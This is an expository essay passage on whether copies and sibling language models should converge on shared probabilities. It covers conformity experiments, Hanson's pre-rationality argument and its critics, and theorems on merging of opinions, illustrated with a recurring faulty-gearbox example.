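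The researchers checked whether the model's activations still represented the original premise, here Salzburg, as it began its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a model is disposed to produce from an intermediate layer. The score is the proportion of cases in which the premise was among the lens's top 100 tokens, minus the same proportion for an unrelated entity. In a second version, they hid the model's earlier answer from it. The scores below cover only answers in which the model gave in.

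| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the models often still represented the premise of the answer they had abandoned. Llama barely did so when its earlier answer was in view, but did when that answer was hidden. Aumann's theorem is about posteriors, and an answer given to match the majority may not express the model's posterior. Copies could therefore agree more in what they state than in what they represent.

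The effect of hiding the earlier answer is just as hard to explain on the Bayesian account. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't, although its weights, the question and the peers' statements were the same. A Bayesian could work out her earlier answer again, so she would learn nothing from seeing it.

Ni and Zou also tested whether the premise could still affect the answer. When they pushed Qwen3.5-4B's activations towards the premise, the original answer became the most likely in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated premise. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, but this evidence is weaker because the margins of error meet. The push had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

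The researchers don't claim that a represented premise is a belief. A low score also doesn't show that a model was persuaded, because scores fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and almost zero for the others when a coordinator ordered the models to give a wrong answer whatever they thought. The questions covered only facts that each model already knew, which made up between 3% and 9% of the collection.

The peers in the main test weren't copies, and none of the models had private evidence. Ni and Zou also ran free debates among three copies of each model, but only Llama gave in often enough to analyse. It had 29 such cases, with a premise score of 0.20. In the first round of debate, counting the answers that copies represented was no more accurate than counting the answers they stated.

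### Copies with different information

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave copies different evidence and compared the results with exact Bayesian answers. In one task, three copies of a Qwen3.5 model each saw a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection of a machine. Each copy stated a probability, and a formula combined the three, counting the shared inspection only once. The result matched the correct posterior in all 32 possible patterns of evidence for both model sizes tested.

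One would expect this result from agents with a common prior. But the task fixed the probabilities, so it tested the copies' ability to calculate with them more than the priors they would bring to an open question. A formula combined their opinions, so no copy had to revise its opinion after hearing another's.

Correct probabilities can also omit information needed for the right verdict, as in the example of the two matching coins. When one copy knew what a customer had ordered and another knew what had been delivered, combining their probabilities gave the right verdict in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications did so in all 60.

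In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), two agents running on the same model each saw half of a maze and had to respond to each other. Over four rounds, they exchanged either their preferred next move or probabilities for all the possible moves.

A simplified version of the researchers' theoretical example shows why exchanging probabilities should help. Alice first gives "yes" a 70% probability. Bob's private fact moves this to either 85% or 55%, and a second fact of Alice's then moves it up or down 10 points. If Bob says 55%, Alice may end at 45% and answer "no". If they can say only "yes" or "no", Bob says "yes" in both cases, and Alice can't tell what he knows. With these numbers, exchanging only "yes" or "no" leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

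This fails if Bob is drawn towards the last number he heard. Suppose his real opinion is 55%, but he adds half the difference between Alice's 70% and 50%, and says 65%. Alice can recover his real opinion only if she knows he does this. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to undo such distortions, using earlier conversations where the right move was known.

Without the correction, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging moves for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. With the correction, all four models solved at least twice as many mazes by the fourth round as without it. Some of this improvement had little to do with what the agents knew. The path ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances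 of down and right did about as well as the correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5.

GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% of the mazes when it could see the whole map. When the map was split between two copies, they solved almost none, even though they sent each other their full responses. Sharing a model evidently wasn't enough for the copies to combine their information.

### What an experiment must record

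To tell the four causes apart, a researcher could show four messages giving the figure 43% to the copy that has read the passing gearbox test, then change one thing at a time.

| Cause | What she changes | What she would see |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled information | Whether the four copies read one failed report or four different ones, with the listener told which | The listener moves to about 20% or about 87% |
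| Conformity | How many copies repeat 43%, with the evidence unchanged | The answer moves with the number of voices |
| Shared bias | Whether the listener hears the others or reconsiders alone | The answer moves about as far either way |
| Copying | Which copy speaks first or explains at length | The answer follows that copy |

She needs to know what evidence each copy held before any exchange and what probability it gave over repeated samples. She also needs every message in order, and a record of whether each copy could see its own earlier answers, because hiding them changed Qwen3.5-4B's behaviour so much. Asking each copy for a private probability afterwards might reveal some of the disagreement that public answers hide.

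Chang and Chang propose measuring what share of a group's total change of opinion occurs in turns that bring new evidence. If the group's probability moves 20 points in such turns and 10 points in others, the measure is two-thirds. But a copy could conform just as a new report arrives, so they also suggest removing evidence and rerunning the debate. If the verdict stays the same without the report that supposedly decided it, something else produced the agreement.

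Combining two existing designs would provide most of this. Hao and colleagues included a control in which copies reconsider alone, but gave the copies no private evidence. Chu and Shen's sensor task has private evidence and a known correct answer, but the copies never communicated. Giving each copy its own sensor reading and then running all three of Hao and colleagues' conditions would show whether copies move towards the correct posterior or merely towards each other.

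## Should agents discard differences in priors that arose by accident?

Ruth and Ines can't remove the difference between their priors by exchanging evidence, but they could ask where those priors came from. If Ruth started at 20% and Ines at 50% only by chance, it seems odd for either to keep preferring her own number.

Hanson (2006) turned this idea into a formal argument for common priors in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. He later illustrated it with an example in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. If you learned that someone had used a brain probe to randomly change your prior a few minutes ago, you would probably want to reverse the change. So some origins of a prior are less rational than others.

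### Probabilities for having had a different prior

The standard model can't represent this kind of reasoning. An agent's prior doesn't vary from state to state, so nobody can be uncertain about anyone's prior or consider what would be true if it had been different. Hanson therefore uses larger states, each consisting of an ordinary state and a list of each agent's prior. A pre-prior is an agent's probability distribution over these larger states. It describes what she would find reasonable to believe if she didn't yet know which priors she and the others would get. Agents may have different pre-priors.

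Let pᵢ be agent i's prior, qᵢ her pre-prior and E any ordinary claim. The pre-rationality condition is

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

If an agent starts from her pre-prior and conditions on who got which prior, she should arrive at the prior she got. This must hold for every possible assignment of priors, including those that didn't happen.

Hanson imagines siblings who each independently inherit either their mother's gene for optimism or their father's gene for pessimism. Suppose Ruth and Ines are sisters, and the 20% and 50% probabilities they give to the gearbox being faulty come entirely from these genes. Ruth's pre-prior must then give a fault a probability of 20% if she got the optimism gene and Ines the pessimism gene, and 50% if the genes were reversed. But Ruth knows that her family's genes have nothing to do with the gearbox, so her pre-prior should also give a fault the same probability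 in both cases, and no pre-prior can meet both requirements.

The general result takes four steps. Suppose one agent has prior P and another has prior P′.

1. The first agent thinks E would be just as likely if the two had exchanged priors. That is, q(E | mine is P, yours is P′) = q(E | mine is P′, yours is P).
2. By the pre-rationality condition, the left side equals P(E).
3. The right side equals P′(E), because P′ would then have been her prior.
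4. So P(E) = P′(E).

The proof uses only one agent's beliefs, so it applies to Ruth even if Ines has different ideas about genetics. But it doesn't establish what their common probability should be, so they could both say 20%, 50% or anything else.

To justify a different prior from Ines's, Ruth would have to believe that the gearbox is more likely to be faulty when she inherits pessimism. Hanson also proves that, once she accounts for her own prior, she must treat everyone else's as unrelated to the gearbox. So each woman has to think that her own genes predict faults and the other's don't.

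In Hanson's other example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only if a smaller universe had been more likely, and that the other's prior is related to the truth only to the extent that it varies with his own. So neither can attribute the disagreement to ordinary inheritance, which works the same way for both and has no connection with the size of the universe.

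Nobody knows any genetics before having beliefs, so Hanson lets the pre-prior reflect such knowledge by conditioning both sides of the equation on background information B. This gives q(E | p₁, …, pₙ, B) = p(E | B). Ruth and Ines may then start with different priors, as long as learning how they got them brings both to the same probability.

### One coin that decides what an AI believes about another

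Wei Dai, who has written two essays on Hanson's argument, reduced the problem to one AI and two coins. A programmer tosses the first coin to choose the AI's prior. If it lands heads, the AI will assign a probability of 0.6 to the second coin landing heads, and if it lands tails, 0.4.

The pre-rationality condition requires a pre-prior that gives the second coin a 0.6 chance of heads if the first landed heads, and 0.4 if it landed tails. If the first coin is fair, only one pre-prior does this.

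| | Second coin lands heads | Second coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin lands heads | 30% | 20% |
| First coin lands tails | 20% | 30% |

Under this pre-prior, the first coin's result is evidence about the second's. If the AI accepts the programmer's assurance that the tosses are independent, the second coin must have the same chance of heads in both rows, but the condition requires 0.6 in one row and 0.4 in the other. So no pre-prior that treats the tosses as independent satisfies the condition. The programmer could have avoided the problem by giving the AI the same prior whichever way the first coin fell.

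The AI breaks no rule of probability by staying at 0.6. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, the AI researcher Abram Demski agrees with Hanson that something is still wrong with it, but he also agrees with Wei Dai's complaint that Hanson doesn't explain how the AI should change.

Hanson suggested that an agent with a reasonable pre-prior should change its prior to whatever the condition requires. Wei Dai answered that the AI might have a pre-prior that gives the second coin 0.6 however the first one landed. Its actual prior then already fits, and the condition fails only in the case where the first coin landed tails. With a pre-prior of 0.5, Hanson's advice would change the AI's prior to 0.5. The prior the AI ends up with therefore depends on which pre-prior it adopts, and the condition doesn't determine that.

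Wei Dai tentatively proposed another repair. The two possible versions of the AI are so alike that each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would have done the same. We can check this bargain by scoring forecasts by their squared error, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. For the AI at 0.6, a forecast of x adds (x − 0.6)² to the expected error. If both versions keep their priors, this adds 0 for itself and 0.04 for the other version. If both move to 0.5, it adds 0.01 for each, so the total falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The AI at 0.4 would calculate the same totals. But the bargain appeals to an AI only if it cares about the accuracy of a version that was never built.

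Hanson replied to the complaint in a comment on Demski's post. He thought it was too hard to find a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point, so theorists should "slowly collect rationality constraints", and he saw his own proposal as one more. Demski answered that his question was narrower, since it concerned an AI that already meets all the usual standards of rationality. He compared Hanson's paper to John Nash's work when Nash first proposed an equilibrium for games, without a theory of how players would reach it. Demski thought one couldn't demand such a theory at the outset, but never finding one would count against Hanson's condition.

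### When the other version is simply mistaken

Another example from the same discussion is harder for Hanson. A lottery with 1,000 tickets gives away a kit for building an AI. Riana wins and builds an AI that assigns every ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. Sally is superstitious about her own tickets, so if she had won, she would have built an AI that assigned her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI knows this and thinks the other AI would have been wrong. It therefore violates the pre-rationality condition, which requires it to assign Sally's next ticket a 1 in 10 chance conditional on Sally having built it.

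Hanson accepted this. He said that someone who reasonably thinks a crazy programmer would have given her crazy beliefs isn't pre-rational as he defined it. His main aim was narrower. He argues that sane people who commonly believe in each other's sanity can't agree to disagree, and he wanted to rule out the frequent reply that such people may have different priors.

Riana's AI seems perfectly rational, so pre-rationality can't be a requirement for every rational agent. A weaker principle still holds, close to one Hanson states near the end of his paper. An agent shouldn't trust her own prior more than someone else's unless she has a reason to think that the process behind it was better at tracking the truth. Riana's AI has such a reason, because Riana worked out the odds from the number of tickets, but the AI in the two-coin example doesn't.

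Some philosophers would reject even this weaker principle. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) imagines infant twins, Jill and Jack, whose parents toss a coin to decide which twin gets a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive and which gets one with the opposite effect. Jill later believes in God and Jack doesn't, though they have the same evidence.

Elga thinks that learning of the toss should lower Jill's confidence only if it suggests that she has violated her own standards of reasoning. A pilot short of oxygen may miscalculate her fuel without noticing, so she should distrust the calculation once she realizes how high she is flying. But if the treatment changed Jill's standards and she applies the new ones correctly, she may conclude that she was lucky. Otherwise, Elga argues, no reasonable person could learn that a coin toss had determined how she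 now judges. That seems absurd, since Jill's parents could show her a film of the toss.

A defender of Hanson could reply that Jill can learn about the toss and correct for it by adopting an opinion she would have reached under either treatment. Elga rules this out by supposing that the treatment still affects her judgment after she has considered everything, including the treatment itself. His argument therefore works best for differences that also affect any attempt to correct them.

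In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Schechter objects that reliability needs an explanation. He compares two people who believe that God gave them their standards of reasoning. One thinks God chose the correct standards out of benevolence, and the other thinks God tossed coins to choose among many coherent sets. Neither has independent proof that her standards are correct, but the first can explain why they would be. The second could be right only by accident, which gives her a reason to doubt that she is right. Schechter leaves open whether anyone can rationally doubt her most fundamental rules of reasoning, but the probability an agent assigns to a gearbox being faulty is not one of those rules.

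*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) argues that learning of an accidental influence on a belief should make us revise it when what we learn is evidence of error, as when someone learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. This can happen even if the evidence permits more than one opinion, because the influence might have made someone violate her own standards. So it doesn't help much to say that the evidence permits both 20% and 50%.

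Aaronson objects to Hanson's argument on different grounds, because he thinks an agent's prior is part of what makes it the agent it is. Julius Caesar thought himself in little danger on the day of his assassination, and on Aaronson's view he would not have been Caesar if he had thought otherwise. Calculating what you would expect under someone else's prior is also very different from adopting it. Caesar's confidence may have been part of who he was, but it's less convincing to say the same of a probability that a model got from the order in which it read some repair records.

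### Agents that have no pre-prior

Demski also doubts that pre-priors can bind real agents. An ordinary agent makes no decisions with a pre-prior and doesn't have one, so it is unclear why a mismatch between the two should matter to her. Still, he finds it reasonable to average your beliefs with someone else's if you discover that they differ only by genetic chance. (He doesn't find it similarly reasonable to average values, though he admits that the line between the two is fuzzy.)

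One of Demski's examples suggests a way to do without pre-priors. Cosmic rays sometimes alter a robot's stored beliefs. Its designer can choose its ordinary prior so that when the robot finds evidence that a ray hit a certain memory cell, it repairs the belief stored there, if it isn't too badly damaged. The robot only conditions on evidence about its own hardware, so it never has to imagine a time before it had a prior. Demski doesn't know how to turn this into a general rule.

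This question is easier to handle for sibling models than for people, because both versions exist and there is a record of how the developer trained them. The developer is also in much the same position as Hanson's imaginary agent with a pre-prior. Before she starts the training runs, she doesn't know which model will end up with which opinion, and she can ask whether she would learn anything about gearboxes from the outcome.

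### Siblings that differ by chance

Training software uses a number called the seed to make random choices, such as the order of the examples. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose drunk programmer set its optimism by hitting number keys at random. The AI learns to predict the world accurately, but the bias still affects its views on anything it doesn't know. Seeds may have a similar effect, so that models trained with different seeds agree where the training data are plentiful and differ where they are sparse.

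Suppose the developer fine-tunes a base model twice on the same repair records, with the same settings but different seeds. Before seeing any test of Ruth's car, one sibling assigns a 20% probability to a faulty gearbox and the other assigns 50%. If the seeds had been swapped, the siblings' probabilities would have been swapped too, but the gearbox would have been no more or less likely to be faulty. By Hanson's result, a sibling that accepts this account can't satisfy the pre-rationality condition while its prior differs from the other's.

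The siblings still need to choose a probability. Averaging their log odds gives 33%, and averaging their probabilities gives 35%. An advantage of averaging log odds, mentioned in a comment on Demski's post, is that the result is the same whether one averages before or after updating on shared evidence. Wei Dai's bargain is also more attractive here, because the other sibling really exists and people may be relying on its answers.

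The same discussion shows that averaging opinions can remove the effect of chance without adding any knowledge. Suppose everyone decides how likely a claim is by rolling a die and dividing the result by ten, so that the average opinion is 0.35. Switching to 0.35 lowers a person's expected squared error by 0.029, whether the claim is true or false. But 0.35 is a poor probability for the claim that the Earth is flat.

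One sibling may also turn out to be more accurate. If the one that said 20% does better on cars that neither trained on, it has a reason to stay near 20%, and the other has the same reason to move there, because a good record supports an opinion no matter who holds it. The siblings should still end up with the same number.

### Siblings that differ in their evidence

Now suppose one sibling model trained on reports from mechanics who had opened gearboxes, and the other on forum posts by owners who had only listened to theirs. The first model's estimate is 50% and the second's is 20%. If more gearboxes had been faulty, the mechanics would have reported more faults, and the first model's estimate would have been higher. Its estimate therefore depends on the truth in the way Hanson's condition requires.

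The second sibling can't keep its 20% if it knows this. To keep it under the condition, it would have to believe that the first sibling's number adds nothing about gearboxes once its own number is taken into account, but it knows that the first sibling's number depends on what the mechanics found. Hanson holds that a difference in information belongs in the agents' partitions, not their priors. On that view, these siblings can share a prior, and the second should treat the first's opinion as a report of evidence it hasn't seen. The first should change its opinion only to the extent that the owners' posts contain information new to it.

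This remains true if the developer tossed a coin to decide which sibling would get the mechanics' reports, because only the choice of recipient was accidental, not the contents of the reports. The first sibling was lucky to get them, and the second can also benefit by learning from the first.

The table lists what each sibling would need to know about its training, apart from the other's opinion.

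| Difference in training | What each sibling needs to know | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Seed or shuffled order | The data, rewards and settings were the same, and chance alone can produce a gap this large | Neither has a reason to prefer its own number, so both should adopt a common one |
| Quality of evidence | What the other trained on, and how those sources got their information | The less informed sibling should move further |
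| Rewards for pleasing answers | Who gave the rewards, and whether they knew the truth | The sibling that received them should discount their effect, much as Riana's AI dismisses Sally's |

A sibling probably couldn't discover any of this by examining its own opinions, so the developer would have to put the training record in its context, and the sibling would have to trust that record. The developer could test whether chance can explain the gap by repeating the training with, say, ten random seeds. If the models' answers ranged from 15% to 55%, chance could explain the siblings' answers of 20% and 50%. If they all fell between 18% and 22%, the sibling at 50% must differ for some other reason.

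Siblings also share accidents of training, which comparing their priors can't reveal. Suppose a different pretraining seed would have produced a base model whose fine-tuned versions put the probability of a gearbox fault at about 45% instead of 33%. The siblings agree on 33%, but that number is still a result of chance. Hanson says that relying on attitudes typical of one's species may not violate pre-rationality. But his condition also applies to a single agent, so if the pretraining seed has nothing to do with gearboxes, it shouldn't affect the siblings' opinions about them either.

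Aaronson takes this argument much further. If a rational agent's prior shouldn't depend on which agent it happened to become, he asks, why shouldn't it equal that of a five-legged extraterrestrial? He concludes that no fact about human genes, or even about the physical world, could determine such a prior. In practice, a developer can afford to average over fine-tuning seeds, but each alternative base model would require another pretraining run.

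## How much disagreement remains after copies pool their evidence?

Suppose a developer asks several copies and siblings of one model how likely it is that a gearbox is faulty, and their answers range from 33% to 80%. If they share everything they have read, the range may narrow. How much disagreement remains depends on why they disagreed. They may have seen different evidence, started from different priors or interpreted the same evidence differently, and random sampling also adds some noise to each answer.

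### Four sources of the range

In log odds, these contributions add up. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A failed gearbox test, for example, had a ratio of three. If the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true, then

log odds of the answer = log odds of the prior + sum of the log likelihood ratios + noise.

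The ratios are the ones the agent itself assigns to the evidence it has seen. Pooling gives every agent the same evidence but does not change the rest of the formula.

**Unshared evidence.** Two copies start at 50%. One reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes it to 80%. The other reads an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which takes it to 33%. Once they exchange reports, each has odds of 4 × 1/2 = 2, so both end at 67%. Averaging their first answers would have given 57%, because an average doesn't combine the evidence in the two reports.

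**Different priors.** Two siblings start at 40% and 60% that the gearbox is faulty and read the same report, to which both assign a likelihood ratio of 99. Their odds rise from 2/3 to 66 and from 3/2 to 148.5, which are probabilities of 98.5% and 99.3%. The gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 20 percentage points to less than one, but the gap in log odds is still 0.81. If Ruth only wants to know whether to repair the car, the two answers are equally useful. The difference matters more to an insurer who must pay out if the gearbox turns out to be sound. The siblings put that chance at 1.5% and 0.7%, so a fair premium based on the first sibling's figure would be more than twice as high as one based on the second's.

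The range shrank only because the report pointed strongly one way. If the siblings had read two reports with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4, the reports would have cancelled out and left them at 40% and 60%. The range would still be 20 points after a thousand such pairs.

Two sibling copies each start with a 50% probability that a gearbox is faulty, then receive the same signals from a new sensor. One treats each signal as 4 to 1 evidence for a fault, and the other treats it as 4 to 1 evidence against. After three signals, their odds of a fault are 64 to 1 and 1 to 64, or about 98.5% and 1.5%. In this case, sharing more evidence increases their disagreement. Their priors differed from the start because, although they agreed on the probability of a fault, they disagreed about what the signals meant.

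**Noise.** Suppose one copy's answers follow a bell curve around 67%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log odds. Ten answers will typically run from about 56% to 76%, and a hundred from about 49% to 81%. The range grows with the number of samples even though the copy's underlying opinion stays the same, so the developer should average each agent's repeated answers before finding the highest and lowest.

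These contributions can also cancel. Suppose one sibling starts at 40% and gives a mechanic's report a likelihood ratio of 4, while another starts at 60% and gives the same report a likelihood ratio of 2. They end at 73% and 75%. Anyone who saw only these two numbers would think the siblings agreed, but a second report of the same kind would take them to 91% and 86%. To find such differences, the developer has to ask each sibling for a probability before it reads any reports and again after each one.

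### Does enough shared evidence make priors irrelevant?

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that agents with different priors will come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence and their priors meet one condition. In their theorem, two agents start with priors over everything that might appear in an endless stream of observations, and they condition on each observation as they see it. The distance between the agents is the largest difference between their probabilities for any claim about the stream.

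Stewart and Nielsen state the condition for two priors, P and Q, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. If Q gives zero probability to every claim to which P gives zero, an agent with prior Q is certain that the distance will fall to zero. If P also gives zero to every claim to which Q gives zero, both agents are certain of it. The theorem also requires well-behaved conditional probabilities, a requirement that is met when each observation has finitely many possible values.

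An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, bases its proof on a ratio. The idea is as follows.

1. After each observation, divide the probability that Q gave to all the observations so far by the probability that P gave to them.
2. An agent with prior P expects the next observation to leave this ratio unchanged on average. The ratio also can't fall below zero. A quantity with these two properties settles down to a limit with probability 1.
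3. If the agents gave different probabilities to what comes next, seeing it would move the ratio. Once the ratio has almost stopped moving, their predictions must be almost the same.

The condition on zero probabilities keeps the limit above zero. Without it, the ratio could halve indefinitely, and the agents' predictions would then never converge.

Suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and another is certain of 60%. Both think any finite sequence of tosses is possible. But one is sure that the share of heads will approach 50% in the long run, and the other is sure it won't, so the distance between their beliefs is 1 before the first toss and still 1 after the millionth. Similarly, a language model normally gives every token at least a small probability, so no sibling model rules out any finite text. But siblings could still be certain of incompatible things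 about the long run, so their beliefs aren't guaranteed to merge.

Merging can also be slow. In an example from QuantEcon, a sceptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%, though neither rules out any bias in between. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. But they still give probabilities of about 59% and 36% to the claim that the long-run share of heads is below 64%. The largest gap of this kind, across all claims about the coin's bias, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so it would take almost 14,000 tosses to reach 0.05.

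Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, study a weaker kind of merging that concerns only predictions about the near future, which are all that matter for many purposes. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair and another spreads her probability evenly over every possible bias. She gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 50%, so Blackwell and Dubins's condition fails. But if the coin is fair, her forecast for the next toss will still approach his.

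The theorem doesn't limit how much agents can disagree after any given amount of evidence. Mailath and Samuelson prove that without restrictions on the agents' priors, each agent's opinion can follow almost any path over any finite run of shared observations. The only real constraint is that if some possible news would raise an agent's confidence, other possible news must lower it. Two agents may therefore be no closer after a thousand shared reports, even if they would eventually agree.

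### When the meaning of the evidence is uncertain

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about claims that will eventually be settled by the stream of observations. "This gearbox is faulty" isn't such a claim unless someone opens the gearbox. Two agents could agree perfectly on how many future tests it will fail and still disagree about whether it is faulty. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that very slight uncertainty about what the tests mean can be enough to cause this disagreement.

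Their main example can be applied to gearboxes. Nora starts with a 1/3 probability of a fault and Karl with 2/3. Nora is almost certain that a faulty gearbox fails 70% of tests and a sound one 30%, give or take half a percentage point. Karl's figures are 72% and 28%, with the same margin. Each also gives a tiny probability to the test being useless, in which case any failure rate is equally likely whatever the state of the gearbox. The table shows their probabilities of a fault after an unlimited number of tests.

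| Failure rate | Nora's probability of a fault | Karl's probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Almost 1 | 2/3 |
| 72% | 1/3 | Almost 1 |
| 30% | Almost 0 | 2/3 |
| 28% | 1/3 | Almost 0 |
| Well away from all of these | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A rate of 70% matches what Nora expected of a faulty gearbox. Karl expected 72% or 28%, so he can explain 70% only by supposing that the test is useless, and he goes back to his prior. Their final probabilities differ by about 1/3 or more in every row. Before the tests begin, each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and the other will not.

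A large amount of evidence can lead someone to ignore it. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers there would impress her, and one with five would impress her more. If a candidate had 2,000, she would begin to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

The severity of this problem depends on how quickly the agents' probabilities fall as the failure rate moves away from what they expected. If they fall as fast as a bell curve, Karl will still regard a 70% failure rate as overwhelming evidence of a fault, and the agents will nearly agree. If they fall slowly, even agents with the same prior for the claim can keep disagreeing indefinitely.

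Suppose Nora and Karl both start out 50% sure that a gearbox is faulty. Nora expects a faulty gearbox to fail 80% of tests and a sound one 20%, while Karl expects 60% and 40%. Both allow for other failure rates, but the probability they give a rate falls with the square of its distance from the one they expect. The rate turns out to be 80%, and Nora becomes certain of a fault. For Karl, that rate is 20 points from what he expected of a faulty gearbox and 40 points from what he expected of a sound one. Doubling the distance divides the probability by four, so his odds of a fault are 4 to 1, and he levels off at 80% however many tests he sees. If Nora had instead expected 70% and 30%, Karl had expected 72% and 28%, and the rate had turned out to be 70%, Karl would have reached 99.8%.

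Copies with identical weights probably have similar expectations about what a test means, so this seems a greater risk for siblings that learned about tests from different records. The disagreement also takes a lot of evidence to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when the uncertainty is small enough, agents' beliefs come close and stay close for a long time before they diverge. Nora and Karl would need about 2,000 tests to tell a rate of 70% from one of 72%. Until then, both would treat a rate of around 70% as strong evidence of a fault. If agents disagree after reading twenty reports about a car, the much more likely reason is that they interpreted those reports differently from the start.

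### Agents that leave things out

Agents with a common prior can also fail to agree because each considers only part of the relevant evidence. Mailath and Samuelson study such agents. Each has a "model", meaning a list of the variables the agent thinks matter. The agent knows exactly how often the claim is true for each combination of values of those variables, and uses other information only to infer their values.

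One of their examples can be applied to whether a used car's odometer reading is genuine. Suppose the reading is either low or high, the pedals show either little or heavy wear, and all four combinations are equally common. One agent looks only at the reading and the other only at the pedals.

| Car | Agent who uses the reading | Agent who uses the pedals | Probability using both |
|---|---|---|---|
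| Low reading, little wear | 50% | 56% | 87.5% |
| Low reading, heavy wear | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| High reading, little wear | 56% | 56% | 25% |
| High reading, heavy wear | 56% | 50% | 87.5% |

Neither agent considers whether the reading matches the wear, which is what matters. In the second row, the range has shrunk to a single point, which is badly wrong. Telling the first agent about the pedals wouldn't help, because it regards them as irrelevant, and the reading and the wear carry no information about each other.

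Mailath and Samuelson prove that this problem is common. Suppose a set of variables determines whether a claim is true, all of them are needed, and the agents' models divide the set between them without overlap. If every combination of values is possible, then in some cases the right probability will lie outside the range of the agents' probabilities. This happens because someone who used all the variables would always be certain, while in some cases every agent is left in doubt.

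They also prove some more encouraging results. Two agents' final opinions will probably be close, however different their information is, if their models lead to sufficiently correlated conclusions or have a large enough common core. In a large group, the average opinion will probably be close to the truth if enough members have sufficiently complete models and their announcements convey what they know.

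Real forecasters seem to behave somewhat like these agents. Mailath and Samuelson cite a study by Giacomini, Skreta and Turén of 75 professionals who predicted American inflation for 2007 to 2014. The forecasters appeared to update in a roughly Bayesian way, but with different models, and they kept those models despite knowing others disagreed.

The opposite problem may be more serious for copies of a language model. Mailath and Samuelson show that agents who share a finite model must end up agreeing after they exchange views, whatever information each started with. If every copy overlooked the match between the reading and the pedals, they would all agree, and nothing in their answers would reveal the mistake. An agent from elsewhere that did compare the two would widen the range of answers, and its answer would be the only one worth listening to.

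### Does a narrow range justify a precise probability?

Suppose the copies have pooled their evidence, the developer has averaged out the noise, and the answers range from 62% to 71%. She could report that range or a single number such as 67%.

One reason to report a single number is that the range may not affect anyone's decision. If Ruth will repair the gearbox whenever a fault is more likely than not, she will repair it at any probability from 62% to 71%.

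Isaac Levi, whose view Stewart and Nielsen discuss, distinguished two kinds of consensus. At the start of an inquiry, a group can agree to suspend judgment among all its members' opinions and the weighted averages of those opinions. This gives a wide range, which usually narrows as evidence comes in, and the group may then reach a second kind of consensus that is supported by the evidence. A precise probability would then be a result of the inquiry rather than an assumption made at the start.

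A theorem by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld supports this picture. It extends Blackwell and Dubins's result from two priors to the set of all weighted averages of any finite number of priors, as long as the original priors agree on which claims have zero probability. The proof relies on the fact that no two members of the set can ever be further apart than the two most distant of the original agents, so the whole set converges when those agents do.

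Stewart and Nielsen show that, under further conditions, opinions can still converge when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose Ruth hears her test result over a bad telephone line and is 90% sure that the car failed. Her probability of a fault is 43% if it failed and 8% if it passed, so she should now put the probability of a fault at about 39%. This way of updating is called Jeffrey conditioning. Agents who use it can start with a range from 10% to 90% for some claim and still end at one stable number, such as 80%. One condition is that the agents come to assign the same probabilities to what they have observed, so the result doesn't cover siblings that read a report differently.

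This defence of precision works only if the range starts wide. Levi's group starts with every opinion in dispute, and the evidence removes the differences. Copies of one model may start close together because they have the same weights. If they do, we can learn little about the evidence from their narrow range at the end. The table compares copies' priors of 45% to 55% with the wider range, 10% to 80%, that reasonable people might hold.

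| Likelihood ratio of the pooled evidence | Range of the copies | Range of the wider set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% to 55% | 10% to 80% |
| 2 | 62% to 71% | 18% to 89% |
| 99 | 98.8% to 99.2% | 92% to 99.7% |

With a ratio of 2, the copies' answers suggest the probability is known to within nine points, but reasonable people who accepted the same evidence could differ by 71 points. With a ratio of 99, leaving out the other priors does much less harm. Adding more copies wouldn't fix the problem in the middle row, because many answers from one model count as little more than one independent opinion.

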